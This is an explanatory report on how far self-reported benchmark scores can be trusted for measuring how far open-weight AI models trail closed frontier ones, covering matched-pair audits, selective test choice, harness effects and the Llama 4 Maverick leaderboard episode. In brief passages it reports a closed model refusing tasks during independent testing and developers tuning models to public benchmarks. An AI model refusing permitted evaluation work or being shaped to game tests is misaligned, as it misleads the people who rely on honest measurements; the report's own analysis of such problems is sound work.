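# How reliable are self-reported benchmark scores for measuring the gap between frontier and open-weight AI models?

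## What is being measured, and who reports it

When a company releases an AI model, it usually publishes the model's scores on a set of standard tests. Analysts and governments use such scores to estimate how far open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. Their estimates depend heavily on whose scores they use. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model, V4 Pro. DeepSeek's published scores suggest that V4 Pro is about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, two American closed models that were then about two months old. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran its own set of tests and on 1 May placed V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

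The two-month figure is CAISI's interpretation of DeepSeek's data. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives a longer lag, placing the model "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the frontier on reasoning tests. Readers will therefore get different lags from the same release depending on whether they rely on its scores or its text.

### Models, benchmarks and harnesses

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful output. The developer of an open-weight model publishes these numbers, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model, alter it or pass it on. Hosting companies, known as providers, sell access to it. DeepSeek, Moonshot (the maker of Kimi) and Z.ai (the maker of GLM) publish their models' weights, as does Amazon with its model Ergo. Anthropic's Claude models and Google's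 Gemini models are closed, meaning their weights are not published. Some companies release both kinds. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and, two days later, released the much stronger GPT-5 as a closed model.

"Frontier" here means the most capable models available to the public on a given date. Developers often have stronger unreleased models, so a lag measured from public release leaves out the time the closed model existed before then. CAISI's trend lines compare American and Chinese models, while most other estimates compare closed and open-weight ones. The two comparisons are nearly the same because most leading open-weight models are Chinese, but Ergo is American and open-weight, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is Chinese and closed.

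A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. GPQA Diamond, one of the most widely used, has 198 graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems, and automated tests check whether the model's code solves them. The usual score is the percentage of tasks the model gets right.

A model's parameters can't answer questions on their own, so every run also needs a harness (or scaffold), the software that supplies the prompts and tools, handles retries and extracts the answer. The harness can affect the score. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks and collects results from others, measured 15% on GPQA Diamond for an older open-weight model, Yi-34B-Chat, which is below the 25% expected from random guessing. The model often failed to give its answer in the required format, and the marking rule gave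 those answers no credit.

### How a score reaches the public

Most scores are self-reported, meaning that the developer first publishes them on its release page or in its technical report. The developer chooses which tests to show, which rival models to include for comparison and how much reasoning effort its own model uses on each question. DeepSeek's headline results, for instance, come from V4-Pro-Max, the mode in which V4 Pro reasons longest.

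An independent score comes from a run by someone other than the developer. A self-reported score and an independent score for the same model on the same version of a benchmark form a matched pair. For example, Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and got an average of 55%, plus or minus three points. Epoch AI attributed the difference to evaluation settings but could not trace it exactly, because people reporting scores often omit the prompt and sampling settings they used.

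That example involves a closed model from an American company, so such discrepancies are not limited to open-weight releases. The independent figure is also not always the better one, because a tester may give a model less help than its developer would, or use a provider that runs it poorly. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government testing body, acknowledges in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that its set-up probably slightly understates what open-weight models can do.

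The third route is leaderboards, which rank many models side by side. Some operators run every test themselves, others copy figures from elsewhere, and some do both. Epoch AI's Benchmarking Hub, for example, combines the group's own runs with results from official leaderboards and primary sources. Epoch records where each figure came from, but for external figures it relies on the benchmarks' creators to verify what others submit. Charts made from such collections tend not to show these sources, so a developer's own number can appear next to one from a controlled run with nothing to tell them apart.

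Five bodies that run their own tests supply most of the independent evidence:

- Epoch AI runs benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, and combines results from many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale of capability.
- Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, publishes an Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* defines as a weighted average of nine evaluations, with every model under identical conditions.
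- CAISI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses some non-public tests and places models on one scale with item response theory, a statistical method from exam marking that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together.
- UK AISI has tracked the cyber capabilities of frontier models since 2023, and in July 2026 it joined CAISI in testing an open-weight model from Moonshot for the UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).
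- METR, a non-profit evaluator, estimates how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete about half the time.

### Gap and lag

How far open-weight models are behind closed ones can be measured as a gap or a lag. The gap is the difference in points, on some test or index, between the best closed and the best open-weight model on a given date. The lag is the number of months since closed models were at the level open-weight models have reached now. For the period from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 ECI points and an average lag of four months. Unlike the gap, the lag depends on a judgement about what counts as catching up. Epoch counted an open-weight model as having caught up once the older closed model was no longer significantly better. If Epoch had required the open-weight model to have a strictly higher estimated score, the lag would have been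 six months.

Gaps in points can be compared only when they are measured on the same scale. When Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the tests in its index in October, the lead of the best closed model over the best open-weight one went from 3 points to 12. The 12-point figure also depends on counting Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, though Moonshot had not yet released the weights. The best model that people could download at the time was 26 points behind the best closed model.

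A lag in months is easier to grasp, but it depends on the date of measurement as well as the model's score. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days from when a closed model first matched or beat an open-weight model's score to when the open-weight model's weights became public. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model was 64 days behind. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, although its score had not changed. Until a stronger open-weight model is released, the lag grows by one day each day, so a figure from the day of release will be lower than one from a few weeks later.

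The lag between closed and open-weight models can be measured backward or forward in time. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek's open-weight R1, released on 20 January 2025, reached the same level on several benchmarks 130 days, or 4.3 months, later. The backward-looking lag for January 2025 is the time since a closed model first reached the level of the best open-weight model, which is 4.3 months. The forward-looking lag for September 2024 is the time open-weight models then took to reach o1-preview's level. This is also 4.3 months, but nobody could have known it in September 2024.

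The backward-looking and forward-looking lags come from one pair of releases but describe different moments. If open-weight developers are speeding up or slowing down, the two lags will differ on a given date. On 3 December 2026, the best closed model on the scale Raschka used, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337. The backward-looking lag was 93 days. The forward-looking lag is the time until an open-weight model reaches 368, which has not happened yet.

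Averaging the recent cases in which open-weight models caught up underestimates the forward-looking lag, because it leaves out the levels they have yet to reach, where the slow cases are concentrated. The published estimates from Epoch AI, CAISI, UK AISI and Raschka all measure past lags. Predicting when today's best closed capabilities will be freely available also requires an assumption about the pace of future releases, and the sources give limited support for one. UK AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps in cyber capability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

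### Why the lag matters

A closed developer that discovers a dangerous use of its model can monitor for it, ban the users responsible, add safeguards or withdraw the model. None of these measures is reliable once the weights are published, because users can remove the model's trained refusals, share copies and run them on unmonitored private machines. UK AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible", while also stressing the benefits of open weights for privacy, cost and research.

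A few months' difference in the lag between closed and open-weight models matters to governments. UK AISI treats the lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed systems can use them to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar capabilities without the safeguards. In July 2026, it put the lag in cyber capability at 4 to 7 months. Other estimates vary with the date and the tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's work, gives about three months in October 2025, four in May 2026, and six to seven for cyber capability alone in October 2026. A defender who plans for two months when the real figure is eight will rush or give up on slower repairs, while overestimating the lag leaves systems exposed.

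For this purpose it matters less whether developers exaggerate than whether some exaggerate more than others. Let C be the true score of the best closed model and O that of the best open-weight model, and suppose that their developers overstate them by b<sub>C</sub> and b<sub>O</sub> points. Then

reported gap = (C + b<sub>C</sub>) − (O + b<sub>O</sub>) = true gap − (b<sub>O</sub> − b<sub>C</sub>).

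If both developers overstate their scores by five points, the errors cancel, but if the open-weight developer overstates by five and the closed one by two, the gap looks three points smaller than it is. The differential bias is the difference between the two overstatements, averaged over many models, so one inflated score does not establish it, however large the inflation.

### How a self-reported score can mislead

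The simplest way a self-reported score can fail is that someone repeats the test under the same conditions and gets a different result. This seems to be uncommon, at least on GPQA, where the evidence is best. Epoch AI compared developers' GPQA scores with its own runs for models from 2023 to 2025 and found that most agreed closely. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond result for V4 Pro before reporting a much longer lag.

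Developers can report accurate scores selectively. A developer that has run thirty benchmarks may publish only the fifteen on which its model does best, and rerunning those fifteen will confirm every score. To guard against this, CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks before it saw the results.

Even when the test is a fair choice, a favourable setup can raise a model's score through the harness, the token budget (the limit on how much text a model may read and write during a task) or the hosting. Epoch AI reported that changing the harness alone changes scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking. Two honest testers can therefore publish quite different scores for the same model, and a comparison between models is reliable only if they were tested under comparable conditions.

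Training for the test is the hardest problem to detect. Benchmark questions may have leaked into a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, or the developer may have repeatedly tuned the model to do well on one kind of question. Epoch AI considers it plausible that open-weight developers do more of this tuning on public benchmarks, since their models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions the public cannot see. An independent rerun on the public questions does not correct for either problem, because the model will do just as well for the new tester as it did for its developer.

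## Do independent reruns of the same test give the same score?

Two projects have compared developers' scores directly with independent ones. Epoch AI checked models from eight developers on GPQA Diamond and found differences of less than three points, none of them statistically significant. *Close, But How Close?* (2026), by Sam Donahue, a fellow of the AI safety research programme SPAR, compared 194 matched pairs of scores on a wider range of tests and found that the developers' scores were five points higher on average. Neither project gives good evidence that one group of developers overstates its scores more than another, but both are too small to rule out a difference of three or four points between groups.

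### Epoch AI's check of GPQA Diamond

For each developer, Epoch AI compared its own score for the best model it had tested with the score the developer reported. It used a z-test, which divides each difference by the standard error, a measure of how much a score typically varies by chance. A difference of more than about two standard errors counts as significant, because chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. The largest difference was one standard error, so none was significant.

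The table leaves out the eighth model, Mistral Large. Mistral had not published a GPQA score for it, so Epoch used an outside evaluator's figure that the company had endorsed.

| Model | Access | Developer's score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference (points) | Standard error | Difference needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
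| Claude Opus 4.1 | Closed | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Grok 4 | Closed | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Open-weight | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open-weight | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| Qwen 3 | Open-weight | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 5.3 |

The average overstatement is 1.25 points for the four closed models and 1.0 for the three open-weight ones. If real, the difference of −0.25 points (open-weight minus closed) would make open-weight models look slightly further behind than they are. But the uncertainty is far larger than the difference: combining the standard errors gives a 95% interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, of about −4.4 to +3.9 points.

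The test is even weaker for any single model. A developer could have overstated Grok 4's score by almost four points, or R1's by six, and the difference would still have been small enough to attribute to chance.

These margins are wider than they needed to be. A score can vary with the choice of questions and with how the model happens to answer them on a particular run. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Wang (2025), which separates these two sources of variation and shows that comparing models on the same questions can give several times more statistical power. Epoch and the developers used the same 198 questions, so the choice of questions can't explain why their scores differ, but it seems to account for most of Epoch's standard error.

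Llama 4 Maverick has the largest difference in the table, with Meta's score 2.8 points above Epoch AI's. Whether chance easily explains that difference depends on how many times Meta ran the test. For a model that gets 67% right, one run of 198 questions has a standard error of √(0.67 × 0.33 / 198), or 3.3 points. Epoch runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, which should cut the noise in the answers to a quarter, but its standard error for Maverick is still 2.8 points. If Epoch ran Maverick the usual 16 times, those figures imply answer noise of about 1.9 points for a single run and 0.5 for the average of 16. If Meta ran the test once, the difference is 1.4 standard errors, which chance easily explains. If Meta averaged four runs, the difference is 2.7 standard errors, and something besides chance, such as a different prompt, probably contributed.

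Researchers need both parties' question-by-question results to settle such cases. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing models this way, and the method would work equally well for two runs of one model. Epoch already publishes logs of its GPQA runs.

Scores normally vary somewhat between honest runs of the same test. When Epoch AI tested OpenAI's gpt-oss with different prompts and temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's answers are), average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Scores from repeated runs with a single set-up varied about as much. *evalci* (2026), a paper on statistical software for comparing benchmark scores, points out that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

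Variation between reruns is a particular problem when the leading models are almost level. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) split saved answers to mathematics competitions into halves. They compared pairs of models that both scored at least 95% on the first half and differed by one correct answer. The order reversed on the second half in 8 of 32 such cases.

Epoch's audit also left out at least one clear mismatch, because it included only one model from each developer. The ten-point difference for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than three of Epoch's standard errors, so that model would have failed the same test. Including this closed model would have raised the closed developers' average overstatement to 3.0 points.

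The audited models are now more than a year old, and GPQA Diamond has become much less useful for exposing inflated scores. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra as the top scorer at 96.3%, so OpenAI could overstate that score by at most 3.7 points. GPQA is also among the easiest tests to reproduce, since the model only has to choose one of four answers and needs no tools. Scores on agentic tests, where a model uses tools over many steps, depend much more on the harness.

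### Donahue's 194 matched pairs

Donahue covered more tests by combining three public collections, as SPAR's *How We Built This* describes. Artificial Analysis supplied 5,031 scores from its own runs. The website LLM Stats supplied 2,315 self-reported scores, and Epoch AI supplied 353, about half of them from developers. Most of these scores could not be compared, because only one source had measured that model on that test.

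The rest were hard to match because the collections use different names for the same model. For example, Artificial Analysis lists "GPT-5 (high)" and LLM Stats lists "gpt-5-high". Donahue had a language model group the variants of each developer's name, then group the models within each developer and give every match a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the score was below 0.85, the language model repeated the task three times with increasing randomness. Donahue's system accepted the match if all three answers agreed, and otherwise rejected it or marked it for a person to review. The same procedure matched benchmark names and kept different editions separate, such as the 2024 and 2025 exams of AIME, an American mathematics competition.

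Each pair then received a grade:

- Gold pairs have the same model, the same version of the benchmark and the same test set-up.
- Silver pairs are uncertain on one of those points.
- Bronze pairs have set-ups that are known to differ.

Donahue discarded pairs with different models or benchmarks, and separately flagged pairs whose score difference was more than three standard deviations from the average for that benchmark, since these could be data-entry errors.

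The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average, with a 95% interval of 3.51 to 6.55. If the pairs are independent, that interval implies a standard deviation of about 11 points in the differences. The average therefore doesn't reliably predict how far apart the two scores in a particular pair will be. Donahue also reports that the distribution is skewed towards large overstatements, so a typical pair probably differs by less than five points.

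This may explain why the methodology page calls a difference of 0.2 points typical of the mean overstatement. The page's example of a matched pair is Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, for which Xiaomi reported 83.7% on GPQA Diamond and Artificial Analysis reported 83.5%. The middle pair in a skewed distribution might differ that little, but the mean overstatement is 25 times as large, so the statement is wrong as written.

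The site also gives two results for the comparison between American and Chinese developers. The main page reports p = 0.29, meaning that if the two groups were alike, chance would produce a difference at least this large 29% of the time. *About This Project* (Donahue, 2026) reports p = 0.13, from a Mann–Whitney test, which compares the order of the differences and ignores their exact size. The main page reports 447 models and 291 benchmarks, while *About This Project* reports 449 and 350. The two p-values most likely come from different versions of the data, though they could also come from different tests. Neither is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

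Exaggeration is only one possible cause of the five points. Donahue's own audit of the method found 27 problems, including a bias towards reasoning models when choosing model variants. If a developer reports a score at maximum reasoning effort and the tester used a lower setting, the developer's score will look overstated even though both scores are accurate. A single language model, Gemini 3 Flash, checked all the matches, so any mistake it tends to make could recur throughout the data.

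Sometimes the independent score is too low. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Artificial Analysis tested Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5 in 2026, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions. Artificial Analysis counted those answers in Fable 5's score. Vals AI, another testing firm, published one set of scores that included the older model's answers and another that treated every refusal as a failure. If Anthropic measured its own scores without these interruptions, comparing them with these independent scores would make its overstatement look larger than it was.

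The five points are best understood as the average difference between the scores developers publish and the scores outsiders get. The much smaller differences in Epoch's audit suggest that set-ups and matching account for a good part of those five points, though the two projects cover different tests and models.

### When a shared bias cancels

A bias that both developers share distorts the gap only when a chart mixes self-reported and independent scores. Suppose independent runs give the best closed model 80% and the best open-weight model 72%, and both developers overstate by five points. Their self-reported scores, 85% and 77%, are still eight points apart, but comparing the open-weight developer's 77% with the independent 80% gives a gap of only three points.

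Exaggeration by both developers also stops cancelling out fully near the top of a scale. The developer of a model that truly scores 97% can overstate by at most three points, while a rival at 89% can still overstate by five. The reported gap on a nearly solved test can shrink for this reason alone, even if both companies are equally inclined to exaggerate.

Donahue's result is a fairly weak reason to expect the biases to cancel. If the 194 pairs were split equally between American and Chinese models, which is the most favourable case, a standard deviation of 11 points would give the difference between the two averages a standard error of about 1.6 points and a margin of error of about three points either way. The true difference would have to be more than four points for a study of this size to detect it four times out of five. The study would be less sensitive if the split were uneven or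 if several pairs came from the same model, because those pairs are unlikely to be independent.

To show that two groups are alike, researchers have to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then show that the whole interval around the measured difference lies within that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses this approach for a different problem, detecting changes in a model's behaviour. A p-value of 0.13 or 0.29 doesn't show that two groups are alike, because a small or noisy study will often produce one even when the groups differ.

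Comparing countries is also an imperfect substitute for comparing closed and open-weight models, because Llama 4 Maverick is both American and open-weight. In Epoch's table, the average overstatement is 1.6 points for the American models and 0.1 for the Chinese ones, a difference of 1.5 points. Grouping the models by access instead gives a difference of a quarter of a point, and the change is entirely due to Maverick switching groups.

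There are hints that self-reported coding scores are inflated more for open-weight models than for frontier ones. LLM Stats' *Benchmaxxed AI Models* compares self-reported coding scores for 49 models with outside evidence from verified benchmarks, community results and users' votes. The self-reported scores mostly agree with the outside evidence, with a correlation of 0.79. But scores for DeepSeek's four models were on average 0.45 standardised units higher than the outside evidence predicts, and those for Moonshot's two were 0.43 higher. The average differences for OpenAI and Anthropic, with nine models each, were close to zero, at −0.10 and +0.05.

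But Alibaba's four Qwen models were at −0.21, so the pattern does not hold for every company that publishes weights. The groups are tiny, the comparison does not use matched pairs, and selective publication alone could produce a positive figure.

Donahue also used the combined data to estimate the gap between the best American and Chinese models in February 2026. The gap was about 6.8% on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, 3% to 5% on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and 1.4% on a scale that Donahue fitted to independent scores alone, using item response theory. Donahue attributes the 1.4% figure to excluding the inflation in self-reported scores.

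That explanation conflicts with the study's main result. If American and Chinese developers overstate equally, removing the overstatement should leave the gap unchanged, and if Chinese developers overstate more, the gap should widen. Artificial Analysis also runs its own tests, yet its index shows the largest gap of the three. A more likely cause is that the percentages are not comparable, because a scale built with item response theory has no natural zero. The same difference in ability can be a large or small percentage depending on where the analyst sets the zero.

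### The shortage of second scores

Larger audits are difficult because most scores have no second score to compare them with. Donahue found only 15 benchmarks with enough scores from more than one source. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results covering 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of these combinations, and just 180 combinations had scores from both the developer and someone else.

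In 181 cases, more than one organisation had reported the same measure, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than 5%. This comparison is cruder than Epoch's or Donahue's because it does not account for sampling noise and covers disagreements between any organisations, including between two outside testers.

It is often impossible to find out why two scores disagree. For the 180 combinations with both a developer's score and an independent one, Reuel and colleagues looked for the basic settings needed to repeat the run, such as temperature and maximum answer length. The developers' entries contained none of these settings, and the independent entries contained 17% of them on average. Scores that only the developer had reported were most common on agentic benchmarks, where the set-up matters most.

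Technical reports for open-weight models seldom include evaluations by a third party. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 such reports and found third-party evaluations in only 8. In 22 of the 40, the developers had copied some or all of the scores for rival models from other reports, so a table that appears to compare an open-weight model with a closed one may combine results from different set-ups. The developers reran the rival models under a common set-up in only 8 of the 40 reports.

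Published scores can also change after release, so an auditor needs to record when each one was collected. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra initially gave Anthropic's Fable 5.1 a score of 87.8% in one comparison. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI lowered that score to 78% within three hours, and it was back up to 83% by the time Fortune published the story.

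The data for a better audit exist. Lin and Lin collected 5,371 self-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, or 10.3% of the possible combinations. Across 13 benchmarks, they matched 824 scores from Artificial Analysis to a developer's score for the same model and benchmark. They used these pairs to study how rankings should treat repeated measurements, but an audit of developers' accuracy could use them too, after checking for differences in test settings. If the differences between paired scores vary as much as they do in Donahue's data, 824 pairs would reduce the margin of error on the differential bias from about three points to one and a half, provided that closed and open-weight models were about equally represented.

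## Which tests and model versions developers choose to publish

Even when every published score is accurate, a developer's choice of tests, rival models and model versions can distort a comparison. Suppose two models are equally capable overall, but the difference between their scores varies from test to test with a standard deviation of four points. If one developer runs 30 tests and publishes the 15 on which its model compares best, its model will seem to lead by an average of about three points, or 0.8 standard deviations.

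### Which benchmarks developers highlight

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded every benchmark that 11 major developers named when they announced 139 models in 2025. They collected the names by hand from press releases and company blog posts, and counted different names for the same test as one benchmark. Of the 139 models, 94 were open-weight, 35 closed and 10 fully open-source. The announcements for 112 of the 139 models named at least one benchmark.

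The announcements included 231 different benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 appeared in the announcement of a single model. The most common test, the 2025 edition of the AIME mathematics exam, appeared in only 47% of releases. The tenth most common appeared in 25%, and the fifteenth in 16%. Two announcements may therefore share only a few tests.

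Developers of closed and open-weight models also favoured different tests. Baack and colleagues ranked each benchmark by the square root of the number of developers using it times the number of releases naming it, to keep a company with many releases from dominating the list.

| Benchmark | Content | Rank among closed models | Rank among open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 1 | 4 |
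| MMMU | College-level questions with images | 2 | 11 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 3 | 3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to existing software | 4 | 7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 14 | 1 |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice knowledge and reasoning | 16 | 2 |

Some of these differences probably have innocent causes. DeepSeek's V3, for example, could process only text, so DeepSeek had no MMMU score to report. But the table shows that an analyst who relies on self-reported scores has few tests on which to compare the two groups. Scores on GPQA Diamond, the most widely shared of these tests after AIME, are now close to the ceiling.

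Developers also build some of the tests they highlight. Baack and colleagues counted 36 benchmarks that a developer had fully or partly created and then used on its own model, and OpenAI alone highlighted 10 of its own. The study covers only what companies advertise, not their model cards or research papers, and nobody outside the companies knows how many tests they ran and chose not to mention. The study therefore can't show how many points selection adds to a typical model's score.

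### Kimi K3's launch table

Moonshot announced Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight model, on 16 July 2026. Its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), has a table of 35 results for K3 and five rivals. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) counted how often K3 outscored three closed models, finding 30 wins against Claude Opus 4.8, 19 against GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 against Claude Fable 5. These totals match Moonshot's figures, which break down as follows.

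| Type of test | Results | K3 above Opus 4.8 | K3 above GPT-5.6 Sol | K3 above Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 8 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Agentic | 12 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Vision | 12 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 35 | 30 | 19 | 12 |

Vision and agentic tests make up 24 of the 35 results in the table. Five tests appear twice, once with tools and once without, so there are 30 distinct tests.

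The comparison with Sol depends heavily on this mix. K3 beat Sol on 19 tests, lost on 14 and tied on one, and Sol has no score on another. K3 therefore won 56% of the 34 available comparisons, but its share would be 47% if the four types of test counted equally. Five of the 19 wins are by less than one point. If a fair coin toss decided each win or loss, a split at least as uneven as 19 to 14 would occur about half the time.

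On the tests scored in percentages, the differences between K3 and Sol have a standard deviation of 3.7 points, so the four points in the example above are realistic. Moonshot could have produced a much more flattering table by dropping the 14 tests that K3 lost.

There are other signs that Moonshot did not simply pick K3's best results. K3 came first outright on only 7 of the 35 tests, while Fable 5 did so on 20. Three of the tests are Moonshot's own, and K3 didn't come first on any of them. Moonshot also wrote that K3's overall performance "still trails" Fable 5 and Sol, a more cautious judgement than a count of K3's wins over Sol would suggest.

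The table's omissions are the larger problem. scaling01 pointed out that it has no tests of long documents, cyber capability, biology or chemistry, and little serious mathematics. Having so few hard mathematics tests hid a weakness in K3. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

Leaving out mathematics hid a poor result, but leaving out long documents did not. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, has a longer table with some results dated 23 July. On its long-document test, K3 scored 74.7% and beat all five rivals. The table also includes CritPt, a test of research-level physics, on which K3 scored 23.4% against 32.3% for Sol.

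The longer table also shows how easily a count of wins can change. K3's score rose from 73.2% to 76.5% on Toolathlon-Verified, a test of tool use, and from 37.6% to 41.0% on APEX-Agents, a test of professional tasks. K3 had lost to Sol and Opus 4.8 on both tests, and the new scores put it ahead of them. DECK-Bench, one of Moonshot's own tests, no longer appears.

If the test conditions were comparable, readers can reasonably conclude from the launch table that K3 was ahead of Opus 4.8 in coding and vision and roughly level with Sol in coding. The table can't show K3's overall rank or how many months it trails, and it contains no evidence on dangerous capabilities in biology. K3 came out a week after Sol, but scaling01 put it four to five months behind the American frontier on Epoch's capability scale.

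News coverage can also be selective. Moonshot wrote that K3 was competitive with Fable 5 and "substantially outperformed" Opus 4.8 and Sol in a trial of four tasks, all of which involved speeding up code for graphics processors. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) presented this as a claim about the model in general.

### Which rivals appear in the table

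A model can also look closer to the frontier if its developer leaves the most capable models out of the comparison. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a November report on a family of open-weight models, compares one of them with GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, which it calls "closed frontier models". The comparison omits Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been available for months, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already announced. On one test of tool use, the K2-Horizon model came close to Luna and Sonnet 5 and beat Terra, which ran at a lower effort setting than the other two. These results may help someone choose an affordable model, but they don't measure the distance to the frontier.

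Narrow comparisons are fine when the developer explains them. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) compares its model with other open-weight models of under 320 billion parameters, the size range the developers were targeting. It adds nine Korean tests, three of them built in-house, because Korean is one of the model's main uses. The developers ran every model themselves with the same settings on each test. A buyer who needs a Korean model of that size would learn more from these results than from another set of English science questions.

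### The Llama 4 Maverick that nobody could download

Selecting a model version can mislead even more than selecting tests, because the published score may belong to a version the developer never releases to the public. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site rates each model from these votes.

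When Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), reported a rating of 1417 on LMArena, which put the model in second place. The announcement attributed this rating to "an experimental chat version", which was different from the version people could download.

According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), LMArena said Meta should have been clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version tended to give long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. LMArena then tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd.

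The fall from 2nd to 32nd exaggerates the difference in quality, since many models had nearly equal ratings. The experimental version dropped only to 5th under an LMArena setting that corrects for length and formatting. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* lists the downloadable version as 15th of 101 models at release on Epoch's capability index.

Meta's scores on conventional tests held up better. *Llama Does Not Look Good 4 Anything*, a commentary on the release, notes that Artificial Analysis confirmed them, "but only on the benchmarks Meta chose". Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Meta had earlier denied a separate accusation that it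 had trained Llama 4 on test questions.

The model that received the 1417 rating was not open-weight, so the rating doesn't show how good open-weight models were in April 2025 and can't be used to measure the gap.

### Picking the best of several versions

A developer can gain from testing several versions of a model even when none is better than the others. Suppose it has ten versions that would each average 70% over many runs, and that a single run has a standard error of two points, which is about the error that randomness in a model's answers alone produces on GPQA Diamond. The developer runs each version once and publishes the highest score.

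Each score has a 93.3% chance of being less than 1.5 standard errors above the true value. The chance that all ten are is 0.933 to the tenth power, or about 50%, so half the time the best of the ten will be at least 1.5 standard errors too high. On average, the best score is 1.54 standard errors too high, or 3.1 points, so the developer will typically publish about 73% for a model whose true score is 70%.

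| Versions tested | Average excess (standard errors) | Average excess if the standard error is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.5 |

This excess disappears when someone else reruns the test, because the new run has new random errors, whereas the advantage from a favourable choice of tests remains. The excess could therefore explain some of the overstatement that Donahue found in matched pairs.

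In practice the versions usually differ in quality, so part of the gain is real. If true quality and random error each have a standard deviation of two points across versions, the observed scores have a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 points. The best of ten versions will then score about 4.4 points above the average. Half of that gain is luck and half is higher true quality, provided the developer releases the version it tested.

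In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta tested 27 unreleased model versions on LMArena in the weeks before Llama 4 came out, and that Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. Developers did not have to publish the scores of versions they abandoned. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the site.

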